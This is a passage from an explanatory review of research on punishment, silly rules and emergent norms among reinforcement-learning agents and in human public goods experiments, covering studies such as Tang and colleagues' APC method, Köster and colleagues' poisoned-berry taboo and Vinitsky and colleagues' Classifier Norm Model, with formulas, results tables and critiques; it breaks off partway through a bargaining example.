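where $r_i$ is the owner's reward and $H(\sigma)$, the entropy, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The first term puts more probability on harmful actions, and the second stops the network from putting all of it on one. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. The researchers then freeze the detector and train the agent's policy.

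When the detector registers a defection, the formula sets the fine in two steps:

1. It decides whether to punish. The probability starts at 1 and falls with the share of past periods in which the target kept defecting despite punishment.
2. It scales the fine by $w = \sigma(a)/\max_{a'} \sigma(a')$, so the most harmful action gets the full fine. The punisher pays $wc$ and the target loses $w\delta$, where $c$ and $\delta$ are amounts that the designers choose.

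In a version of the public goods game that allowed partial contributions, $w$ was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two partial contributions, and 0 for a full contribution.

The detector measures harm to its owner, which may not be harm to the group. An agent that picks an apple its neighbour was about to take hurts the neighbour, even in a full patch where the group loses nothing. Also, unless the detector gives every action exactly the same probability, at least one action is always above the threshold and counts as defection. These problems matter less in the games Tang and colleagues used, where an action that hurts one agent usually hurts the others too.

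They tested APC in four games besides the public goods game, setting the fine and its cost to the same amount each time and choosing that amount to offset the gain from defecting:

| Game | The dilemma | Fine and cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Coins** (2 agents) | Taking the other's coin earns 1 and costs the other 2 | 1.1 |
| **Snowdrift** (4 agents) | Clearing snow earns everyone 6 but costs the clearer 4 | 2.1 |
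| **Stag Hunt** (4 agents) | Hunters share 10 for a stag, which takes at least two of them; one agent alone gets 1 for a hare | 0.4 |
| **Foraging** (12 agents) | Some agents can take forbidden berries worth 4, which cuts the value of common berries from 3 to 1 | 0.7 |

To see which parts of the method mattered, they replaced the trained detector with a random one, and separately fixed the probability of punishing a defection at 1. The group's rewards from the environment, averaged over five runs, were:

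| Game | Full method | Random detector | Always punishes defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| **Snowdrift** | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| **Foraging** | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Punishment helped only when it followed defection. The adaptive probability made almost no difference here because all the agents used the same method and soon stopped defecting. It mattered against opponents that always defected. The full method gradually stopped punishing them, while the version without the adaptive probability kept giving up reward to punish them.

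### Why the cost drops out

Tang and colleagues prove that APC agents converge to mutual cooperation in the public goods game if the fine is above 0.1. The proof subtracts $b$, the payoff an agent expects to lose by punishing others, from its payoffs for both contributing and free-riding, so $b$ cancels when the agent compares the two.

It cancels because the agent loses $b$ either way. The policy network decides whether to contribute, clear snow or take a coin, but not whether to punish, even though punishing lowers its training reward. The agent could avoid this only indirectly, for example by keeping defectors out of sight, since agents can't punish what they don't observe. APC thus solves the problem of whom to punish and how severely, but takes for granted that a self-interested agent would give up reward to punish.

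In the experiments, agents needed somewhat larger fines than the proof suggests, and the cost did have some effect. With fines of 0.3 or more, everyone cooperated at every cost from 0 to 1.4, but with a fine of 0.2, they all did so only when the cost was 0.4 or less. Tang and colleagues explain that a high cost makes cooperation harder to learn when the fine is weak.

The rewards in the table leave out both the fines and what agents paid to impose them. This makes little difference once agents have stopped defecting, but it can make a large difference before then. In the public goods game, Tang and colleagues set the fine and its cost to 0.7 each. If all five agents free-ride and each fines the other four, they impose 20 fines and together lose 28 in one round. Full cooperation earns the group only 10 more per round than universal free-riding, so making up that loss takes almost three rounds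 of full cooperation. The reported learning curves would not include the loss.

### Do agents choose to punish when they can?

Tang and colleagues' comparisons with other methods are better evidence on this question, because most of the agents in them had punishment as an ordinary action they could use or ignore. Independent learners trained with advantage actor-critic did not learn to punish effectively in any of the four games. Agents trained with LOLA, which accounts for the other agents' learning, did somewhat better in Coins but still took some of each other's coins. A method that mixes the agents' rewards did well in several games, but its agents are not purely self-interested.

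Two other methods added a pseudoreward for punishing. One of them rewards agents for punishing along with the group. In Coins, this pseudoreward solved the second-order problem, but it led both agents to punish every action and collect hardly any coins.

Most studies don't let agents choose whether to punish. Most earlier attempts to combine punishment with deep reinforcement learning rely on punishment rules defined from outside, according to *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), which also combines the two. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), for instance, agents use Q-learning to decide whether to cooperate, but cooperators punish the defectors around them with a fixed probability.

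Evolutionary models let punishers compete with cooperators who don't punish. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) lists several conditions that have stabilised punishment in such models, including concern for reputation, selection between groups, voluntary participation, coordination among punishers and spatial structure. It also notes that a punisher in these models keeps punishing until it changes its whole strategy, for example by imitating someone more successful. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) found in *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* that feedback from the state of the game can partly mitigate the second-order problem under certain conditions. These are partial solutions for populations under selection, whereas a learning agent can drop punishment as soon as punishing no longer increases its reward and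 keep the rest of its policy.

That leaves two direct tests with self-interested learners: Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations with the smaller bounty, and Tang and colleagues' independent learners with a punishment action. Neither group learned to give up reward to punish effectively. These results don't show that such learning is impossible, because the tests cover only a few algorithms and amounts of forgone reward, and a patient agent can in principle profit from punishing. The Harvest agents of 2017 did learn to spend time firing their beams, but they did so to get rid of competitors.

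## Does enforcing a rule leave the group better off once the punishment is paid for?

Even when agents do learn to punish rule-breakers, the group may lose by it, because every punishment destroys some reward. Enforcement breaks even when the reward it adds by changing behaviour equals the reward that punishers and their targets lose. Suppose agents make $n_c$ correct punishments, each of which lowers the group's total reward by $k_c$, and $n_m$ misdirected ones, each of which lowers it by $k_m$. The group gains if

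$$\Delta B > n_c k_c + n_m k_m ,$$

where $\Delta B$ is the rise in total reward, before punishment losses, over what the group would have earned without the rule. $\Delta B$ keeps growing for as long as agents behave better, whereas the losses stop growing once agents no longer need to punish. The same rule can therefore fail this test over ten rounds and pass it over a hundred.

### A berry with delayed poison

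In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of twelve agents, each with its own neural network and reward. Eight of the twelve played in each 1,000-step episode, walking around a map and eating berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, and berries grew back so fast that agents hardly competed for them.

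One colour of berry was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry, after which every berry earned that agent 1 point instead of 4. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it could hardly learn which one had caused the loss. Researchers call this a credit assignment problem.

The experiment had three conditions. The first had no rule. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it changed colour in a way the other agents could see but it could not. In the third, a harmless berry was also taboo, which Köster and colleagues call a "silly rule".

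All agents could fire a punishing beam, with these effects on their rewards:

| | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target is marked** | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| **Target is not marked** | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The punisher always loses 20 when it fires, but it also gains 35 if it hits a marked agent. The target loses the same 35, so this reward is a transfer within the group. The bounties in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, by contrast, came mostly from outside the group.

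A poisoned agent loses 3 points on each berry it eats. For the group to break even, a correct punishment must therefore prevent agents from eating about seven berries while poisoned, and a misdirected one about eighteen. Suppose an agent eats a berry every 10 steps, including the poisonous one at step 200. From step 300 onwards, it eats about 70 berries and loses 210 points. Preventing that loss would make up for ten correct punishments, but not for four misdirected ones.

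Some violations do no harm. An agent loses nothing by eating a poisonous berry in the last 100 steps of an episode or when it is already poisoned. Fining these violations can benefit the group only by changing what agents do in later episodes.

### Agents learned to punish before they learned to obey

At first the agents acted at random and often hit others that had broken no rule. They soon stopped hitting them, which raised the group's total. They stopped soonest in the condition without a rule, where hitting never earned the punisher anything.

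In the two conditions with a rule, agents then got better at hitting marked agents, and the number of correct punishments rose steeply. The agents started to eat fewer taboo berries only after that. Punishments then fell because there were fewer violations to punish. A taboo gives an agent no reason to change its diet until others enforce it reliably. Once they do, the punishment comes much sooner after eating the berry than the effects of the poison do, so the agent can connect the punishment with the berry.

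Agents with a rule soon spent less time poisoned than agents without one, whose time poisoned never fell. After the initial learning, the group with a rule also earned a higher total reward, even with all punishment losses subtracted. However, Köster and colleagues compared the conditions separately at each stage of training, so they did not subtract early losses from later gains. Those early losses would count if agents learned in a real setting.

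### Why a pointless rule can help

For part of the training, the groups with the silly rule earned the most, even though the rule would be expected to make them worse off. Each punishment for eating the harmless berry lowers the group's total reward by 20, and the group gains nothing directly when agents avoid that berry.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. To punish, an agent has to recognise a marked agent, chase it and aim, and these skills are the same whichever taboo the target broke. A second taboo roughly doubles the violations early on, so agents get more practice and learn to punish well sooner. Agents have to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately, but they learn this faster when punishment is quick and reliable. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, although their map held twice as many.

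To test what individual agents had learned, the researchers took copies from different points in training and put each in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Copies trained with the silly rule punished the marked agent sooner and avoided the poisonous berry more. Across the 15 populations trained with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training also spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance. Populations that learned faster in general would show the same pattern, so the comparison between conditions is better evidence for the practice effect than these correlations.

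The gain in net total reward was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided the training, which lasted about a billion steps, into ten equal periods. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more than groups with only the important rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, but only the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for ten comparisons. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the first version of the study, the gain also appears in the middle of training. In the published abstract, the researchers write that the second taboo "further improves overall returns" without mentioning that the gain was temporary.

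An intermediate version, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), is more explicit. It suggests two reasons why the gain disappears even though agents with the silly rule still avoid poison better: the group keeps losing reward by enforcing a useless rule, and agents may avoid taboo berries clumsily, for example by moving more slowly.

### Silly rules as a source of information

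*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) had already proposed that silly rules have a different benefit. They let members of a group find out whether others are still willing to enforce its rules. One of the paper's examples comes from the Awá people of Brazil, whose men put only dark feathers on their arrows. Others mock the one man who uses bright feathers and unusually long arrows, although his choice harms nobody. Anyone who sees this learns that the group still punishes people who break its rules.

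The test used simulated groups of 100 agents that met in random pairs. In each meeting, one agent was the possible victim of an outsider and the other was a bystander. The outsider obeyed the rule only if the bystander was a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gained 1 if the outsider obeyed and lost 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gained and lost nothing. Punishers lost a small amount in every meeting to signal that they would punish. Agents didn't know how many of the others were punishers, but they could estimate it from the bystanders they met, and they could leave the group for good. Apart from the loss from signalling, staying was worthwhile only if more than half were punishers.

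Meetings under silly rules came on top of the important ones. If 90% of meetings were silly, agents had ten chances to observe a bystander for each important meeting. The effect depended on what the agents already knew:

| Situation | Punishers | Agents' estimate | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable group** | 60% | Confident and correct | Groups lost more members and collapsed more often |
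| **False alarm** | 60% | Uncertain | With cheap signals, more groups survived |
| **Real decline** | 40% | Uncertain | With cheap signals, groups broke up sooner, which was better for their members |

After the false alarm, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly meetings still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

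The signals had to reduce a punisher's payoff very little. If the loss is 0.02 per meeting and 90% of meetings are silly, a punisher loses 0.2 for every important meeting. If 60% of the group are punishers, it gains an average of only 0.1 from that important meeting, because it is the victim half the time and can then expect $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. Such groups collapsed rapidly. In the simulations of a real decline, the loss was 0.0005.

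Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' agents gain information about one another, while Köster and colleagues' agents gain skill. In both cases the benefit should run out, since agents eventually know how many punishers there are or have mastered the beam. After that, a silly rule only adds losses. (Silly rules also have a use in testing. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 of them, such as a requirement to write more than 400 words, to check whether language models can pick up a community's rules from its interactions. A model is unlikely to have met such rules in its training data, so if it follows them, it must have learned them from the community.)

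### A rule that protects agents from themselves

The berry experiment is weaker evidence about social dilemmas than its results might suggest, because eating the poisonous berry harms only the agent that eats it. An agent that knew about the poison would avoid the berry without any rule, so its own reward does not conflict with the group's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important only if obeying it directly benefits someone else, so by their definition the taboo on the poisonous berry is itself a silly rule.

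In a game like Clean Up, an agent that fully understands the situation still gains by leaving the cleaning to others. To prevent this, the threat of punishment has to outweigh that gain for as long as the gain exists. Köster and colleagues' agents, by contrast, only had to learn something that was already good for them. Their experiment shows that a group can gain more from enforcement than it loses to punishment when enforcement corrects ignorance, but not whether it can when enforcement has to deter free-riding.

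The environment also did much of the work. It determined which berries were taboo, marked the agents that ate them and paid the punishers. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" for punishing and did not show that punishment would arise without one. (Whether agents can form a norm of their own is a separate question.)

The researchers hid each mark from the agent that carried it because, as they explain in the 2021 version, an agent that saw its own mark could have solved the credit assignment problem trivially. A designer who can mark violators could therefore show them the mark, without any fines. This warning would probably have worked better than punishment, which was itself better than having no rule.

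### What people lose by punishing one another

In laboratory public goods games, people do face a social dilemma, and they often punish without being paid for it. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed this in experiments published in 2000 and 2002. Participants learned what the others in their group had contributed and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Some groups stayed together throughout, but *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes sessions in which the experimenters formed new groups after every round, so a punisher could not expect to benefit from the target's later contributions. Participants still punished free-riders, and contributions rose. However, Engelmann and Nikiforakis list both studies among those in which groups often earned less when they could punish.

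In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) adapted this design for 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each member had 20 tokens per round, and every token a member contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In the rounds with punishment, members could assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three.

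Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total and each deduction point removes 4, so a point must raise contributions by about 6.7 tokens to break even. In Boston, participants spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing a member who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. That cost the group about 11 tokens. To make up for it, the target would have had to contribute about 18 tokens more than otherwise, nearly a full round's endowment.

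When participants could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative. The difference was closely related to what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. This includes free-riders punishing other free-riders. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities it was as harsh as the punishment of people who contributed less than the punisher. Revenge was apparently one motive, since across all cities combined, people who were punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next.

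Misdirected punishment removes 4 tokens from the group per deduction point, as all punishment does, and it also weakens deterrence. A player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20, so fines can outweigh that gain only if free-riders receive over four more deduction points than contributors do. If contributors receive just as many, contributing doesn't protect them. Consistent with this, low contributors responded less to punishment in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −0.87 across the 16 cities. According to the account of the study in *Anti-social Punishment*, contributions stayed roughly level throughout the rounds with punishment in seven cities, including Athens, Istanbul and Minsk.

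### Ten rounds or fifty

Whether punishment leaves a group better off can depend on how long the game lasts. With Herrmann and colleagues' payoffs, suppose a group uses ten deduction points in its first few rounds, which costs it 40 tokens, and its members together then contribute five more tokens per round than they would have without punishment. The extra contributions raise the group's total earnings by 3 tokens per round. If they start in the first round, the group is 10 tokens behind after ten rounds, breaks even in the fourteenth and is 110 ahead after fifty.

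Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of these two lengths in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). According to the magazine Reason, average earnings over ten rounds were lower with punishment than without it. In the fifty-round games, groups with punishment also started out behind, but their earnings then rose rapidly, while earnings in the groups without it fell throughout. Once players understood that free-riding would be punished, they contributed so much that the cost of punishing dropped almost to zero. In the berry experiment, punishments likewise rose first and faded once agents obeyed. According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, cooperation suffered at the very end, when some players risked free-riding and others punished with impunity.

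A much larger experiment suggests that extra rounds are not enough. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, length and whether players could chat. They collected data from 7,100 people in 360 conditions, and paired each game with punishment with an otherwise identical one without it. They measured net earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. The table gives results from their second wave, which tested 20 settings with 8 to 12 repetitions each:

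| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributions, average** | 74% | 82% |
| **Net earnings, average** | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| **Net earnings, least favourable setting** | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| **Net earnings, most favourable setting** | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Punishment raised contributions but slightly lowered net earnings on average. Net earnings fell more in the first wave, from an average of 0.71 to 0.63. The two extreme settings probably exaggerate how much the true effect varies, because Alsobay and colleagues attribute only 37% of the variation between settings to real differences and the rest to chance.

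Whether players could communicate mattered most. When the researchers scrambled the data on which groups could chat, their statistical model's prediction error rose by 60%, more than three times the increase for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could communicate. One plausible reason is that groups that can talk agree on what to punish and how severely. The games had at most 30 rounds, so these results don't contradict the benefit that Gächter and colleagues found over 50 rounds.

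The size of the fine relative to the cost of imposing it hardly helped to predict whether a group would gain, although this ratio is central to most models of punishment. Alsobay and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect a limitation of their model. Still, the model predicted the second wave far better than people did. None of the 553 people who tried matched it, and the 53 academics among them did no better than the rest.

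### Who ends up richest?

Punishment can also leave a group's average payoff unchanged while those who punish earn less. In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round they could cooperate, defect or pay to punish the other player, while a control group could only cooperate or defect. The option to punish increased cooperation but not the average payoff. Harvard's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008) reports that, of the 104 students, the five highest earners never punished and the lowest earners tended to punish most often.

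This doesn't prove that punishing made players poor, because a player who meets many defectors both earns less and has more reason to punish. *When Punishment Pays* objects, more fundamentally, that players in this experiment had to punish *instead of* cooperating, whereas in most studies they first decide whether to contribute and then whether to punish. Pairs also have little need for fines, because withdrawing cooperation already hurts only the defector. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much fines help larger groups.

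## Can agents form a norm of their own, and is it a good one?

In the berry experiment with delayed poison, agents learned to enforce and obey a rule built into the environment. Even studies of how norms emerge often start from a rule that the designers wrote. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated 100 agents in a pandemic, with a built-in rule that infected agents must stay out of public places. They found that self-isolation spread sooner when agents could hint at disapproval as well as impose quarantine.

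Vinitsky and colleagues left open what the norm would punish. Their Classifier Norm Model gives each agent a way to learn what its group punishes and a motive to join in the punishment. What the group ends up punishing depends on what its members happen to do early in training.

### Learning what the group punishes

The model assumes that punishment is public, although rewards and policies stay private. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to traffic, where rival car makers won't publish their cars' rewards but everyone nearby can hear a horn. Training combines four steps:

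1. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, all agents receive a record of what the potential punisher saw, $c$, and whether it fired ($z = 1$) or not ($z = 0$).
2. Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network $\Psi_\phi$ that predicts from $c$ how likely punishment is. Over $M$ such records, it minimises the loss
$$\mathcal{L}_\phi = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)} \Big[ z \log \Psi_\phi(c) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi_\phi(c)\big) \Big],$$
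which is small when the network gives a high probability to punishments that happened and a low one to those that didn't.
3. When the agent itself observes $o$ and has a chance to punish, it receives the pseudoreward
$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it fires and } \Psi_\phi(o) \geq 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it fires and } \Psi_\phi(o) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not fire.} \end{cases}$$
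4. The agent learns a policy that maximises its reward from the environment plus this pseudoreward. The policy also receives the classifier's prediction as an input.

The pseudoreward deals with the second-order free-rider problem by making agents want to punish. It therefore doesn't explain why a self-interested agent would.

The way the classifier was trained helps explain how a norm gets started. The researchers averaged the loss separately over the cases with and without punishment, so both kinds counted equally however rare punishment was. Suppose half the agents within range are grey and half red, and others fire at 3% of the grey ones and 1% of the red ones. With an ordinary loss, the classifier would learn to output 0.03 for grey and 0.01 for red, and would never recommend punishing anyone. With equal weights, it outputs about 0.60 for grey and 0.33 for red.

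Anything that agents punish more often than average therefore counts as disapproved. The pseudoreward then leads agents to fire more at grey agents and less at red ones, which widens the gap between how often the two are punished. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

### Two games with several ways to cooperate

They tested the model in two games where agents must work for the group and must also agree on which work to do.

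In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a map with 384 berry sites, each planted with red, green or blue berries. The more sites have the same colour, the faster berries of that colour grow. Agents can replant sites in another colour, but this takes time they could spend eating. Eight agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight get 2 for a green one and 1 for any other.

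The second game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, so agents that clean both equally achieve nothing.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and tends to turn grey if it only eats, so the classifier can identify a free-rider from a single image. A hit from the beam freezes its target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit on a marked agent subtracts 10 from its reward and removes it for 25 steps.

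The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared the results with those of agents that used the same learning algorithm without the pseudoreward. Groups with the model coordinated better. In the berry game, the most common colour filled more than half the sites on average. Net total reward, not counting the pseudoreward, rose in both games.

Agents fired about as often as before in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so less punishment does not explain the gain. They did, however, choose different targets. In the berry game, the model raised the risk of being hit for free-riding or planting the second most common colour, relative to the risk for planting the dominant colour, so an agent could reduce its punishment by planting the dominant colour too.

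The researchers then changed one part of the model at a time in the cleaning game, with ten runs each:

| Change to the model | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|
| **Classifier keeps learning throughout** | Rises sharply at first, then falls quickly |
| **Agents learn only from punishments they observe themselves** | Better than without the model, but worse than with public punishment |
| **Pseudoreward of 0.9 and penalty of 0.9, instead of 1 and 2** | Slightly lower, still better than without the model |

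In the weaker version, an agent could gain by firing against its classifier's prediction if doing so won it an extra apple, worth 1.

The full model stops training the classifier after 50 million steps in this game and after 100 million in the berry game. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two reasons why this helps. Once agents stop free-riding, the classifier gets no more examples of free-riders being punished and may forget the earlier ones. Agents also occasionally hit cooperators while exploring, and with few free-riders left to hit, the classifier may learn to label cooperation as punishable. Freezing the classifier prevents both problems, but the agents can then no longer change which behavior they classify as punishable.

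The model doesn't work everywhere: it was the method that led both agents to punish every action in Tang and colleagues' comparison in Coins.

### Groups that settled on blue

Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happened to plant blue early and punish free-riders, their classifiers learned to approve of planting blue. Vinitsky and colleagues say this is why results differed so much between runs.

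The rules of the game show how bad this outcome is. When every site has the same colour, berries grow three times as fast as when each colour has a third of the sites. If agents share all the berries equally, and an agent gets one berry in the mixed case, their rewards are:

| Sites planted | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A third of each colour** | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
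| **All blue** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **All red** | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| **All green** | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

A group with a blue norm does more than twice as well as one that can't agree on a colour, but a third worse than one that settles on red or green. Moving from blue to red would be a Pareto improvement, since half the agents would gain and nobody would lose.

Punishment is only part of what keeps such a group from switching to red. Red berries hardly grow while few sites are red, and each replanted site slows the growth of blue ones. If berries were shared equally, even agents that prefer red would be worse off than with all sites blue until more than 256 of the 384 sites had been replanted, and the group's average would recover only after about 307 had been. Agents that learn by small changes to their policies therefore have no reason to start replanting.

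Vinitsky and colleagues consider this a realistic feature in a model of human societies, which also keep bad norms, but it is a serious weakness if the agents are meant to serve a group. They acknowledge that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

### Punishment can stabilise almost anything

Biologists already knew of this problem in 1992, when Boyd and Richerson studied it with evolutionary models in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, punishing only free-riders sustained substantial cooperation in one of these models. In another, punishers also punished cooperators who failed to punish, and any behaviour could then become stable.

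For example, suppose a norm requires each of five agents to destroy one unit of its own reward every round. If an agent refuses, each of the others fines it 0.5 and loses 0.3 by doing so. Agents also fine anyone who fails to impose a required fine.

- An agent that refuses to destroy its unit saves 1, but the other four fine it a total of 2.
- An agent that doesn't fine the refuser saves 0.3, but the three agents that did their duty fine it a total of 1.5.

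Nobody gains by deviating, so the norm is stable and the group loses 5 per round. The argument holds whether or not the required act helps anyone. If destroying a unit gave each of the others 1, the same fines would support a very good norm. Because everyone obeys, nobody has to impose a fine. An observer who saw full compliance and no punishment could not tell from that alone whether the norm was useful.

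The result depends on agents punishing those who don't punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this a questionable assumption about real people. In the Classifier Norm Model, the pseudoreward replaces this further punishment.

The argument also assumes that agents can't leave. If they could, they would abandon a group that made them destroy their own reward whenever they could earn more alone. But being able to leave protects agents only from norms that are worse than having no group, and the blue-berry norm is much better than that.

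Agents may also struggle to reach or keep a stable outcome when they can choose from a wider range of strategies. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allowed every possible strategy in a public goods game with punishment, including ones that punish contributors. Coordinated punishment of free-riders could evolve, but antisocial and opportunistic strategies limited its stability. So punishment can support bad norms and doesn't reliably keep good ones in place.

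### Inferring rules from what others do

Agents can also come to share rules without punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that assume most others follow the same rules and try to work out what those rules are. An agent that sees another walk past an apple it would normally eat may infer that a rule forbids taking it.

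Each agent starts with a list of 68 possible rules and gives each a probability of 5%. After every step, it updates its belief in rule $\nu$ by

$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid h, s, \nu)\, P_t(\nu),$$

where $\pi(a \mid h, s, \nu)$ is the probability that the others would have acted as they did, given the history $h$ and the current state $s$, if they were following the rule. Suppose each observation is three times as likely if the rule holds as if it doesn't. Six observations then raise the probability from 5% to over 97%.

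The agents plan with a model of their environment instead of learning by trial and error. They also have a built-in motive to obey. Breaking a prohibition they believe in carries an internal penalty of 1, equal to the value of an apple.

The test environment combined Harvest and Clean Up with private territories. In one experiment, a newcomer observed three experienced agents that followed five rules. Among other things, the rules banned taking apples from another agent's territory, required "cleaners" to clean the river and required "farmers" to give them apples in return. The newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error need millions.

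The newcomer also learned many rules that didn't exist. By the end, it had adopted 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of its rules were real. That is roughly four real rules and nine imaginary ones. Some of the imaginary ones overlapped with real rules. Others came from coincidences. For example, the agents kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was very dirty and concluded that moving then was forbidden.

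The five rules clearly benefited the group. Total reward kept growing over the episode when the experienced agents followed the rules, but not when they followed none. Far fewer apple fields dried up when they followed the rules. The duty to clean helped a lot. The rule against picking apples where few remained had little effect, possibly because the apples that agents gave up offset those that grew back.

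But Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had chosen those rules. To see what agents would come up with themselves, they put together three learners with no rules to copy. Each agent picked some rules at random, weighted by its beliefs, obeyed them for 15 steps and then picked again. An agent trying out a rule looks like one that is sure of it, so the others become more confident in the rule and obey it more often.

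The agents did converge on shared rules over 13 runs, but many of the rules were useless. One of the most common was a sensible duty to clean the river, which appeared in about eight runs. A rule against moving at all when the river was more than 55% dirty was just as common, although it would keep agents from walking to the river when it most needed cleaning. In about six runs, agents agreed not to move while facing east. (The paper prints these frequencies as 0.61% and 0.46%, but with 13 runs they can only be fractions.)

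Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute the useless rules to the agents' built-in reluctance to break rules, and expect better rules from agents that weigh whether obeying is worthwhile. As in the blue groups, agents turned an accident into a convention because they were disposed to conform regardless of the convention's effects.

Good rules can also disappear. In another experiment, agents had limited lifespans, and newcomers that knew none of the rules replaced those that died. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The duty to clean, which had been one of the group's most useful rules, and the duty to pay both died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each applied to a single role and newcomers had few examples to learn from.

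### Protecting the worst-off

A designer can instead give agents a standard for judging their own conduct. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) used the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to whoever has least. Their RAWL-E agents receive a pseudoreward of 0.4 for an action that improves the position of the worst-off agent, and lose 0.4 if they could have improved it but didn't.

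Four agents gathered berries to stay alive and could throw berries to one another. In one scenario, each agent could harvest only its own plot, and some plots were richer than others. The researchers measured an agent's well-being by how long it could survive on its current health and the berries it carried. These are the averages over 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps:

| | Ordinary agents | RAWL-E agents |
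|---|---|---|
| **Total well-being** | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| **Well-being of the worst-off agent** | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| **Gini coefficient of well-being** | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Total berries eaten** | 18.9 | 20.6 |
| **Berries eaten by the worst-off agent** | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| **Steps survived** | 47.4 | 48.2 |

The group became more equal and its total well-being rose by 16%, but the differences in how many berries the group ate were not statistically significant.

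Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once 90% of agents share it, whether or not anyone punishes deviations. In one such norm, healthy agents with berries to spare threw one to a neighbour who was doing badly. The environment made this easier to learn by rewarding all agents, including the ordinary ones, with 0.5 for throwing a berry to another. RAWL-E agents also have to observe everyone's well-being, while the Classifier Norm Model requires observing only public punishments.

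Choosing the outcome that is best for the worst-off agents (maximin) would not necessarily have moved the blue groups to red. In the calculation above, every agent gets 3 if all sites are blue. If all are red, the agents that prefer green still get 3 and the other half get more, so maximin ranks the two outcomes equally. To favor red, a designer would need to add a second criterion, such as choosing the higher total when the minimum is the same.

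### Agreeing to cooperate but not on the terms

Even if a group rules out blue, it still has to choose between red and green. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call a situation like this a bargaining problem, in which agents have several good ways to cooperate but disagree about which is best.

If their positions are symmetric, they can toss a coin that both can see. Otherwise, reasonable standards of fairness may conflict. Suppose two players get nothing unless they choose the same option, and the options pay as follows:

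| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Worst-off | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose A** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
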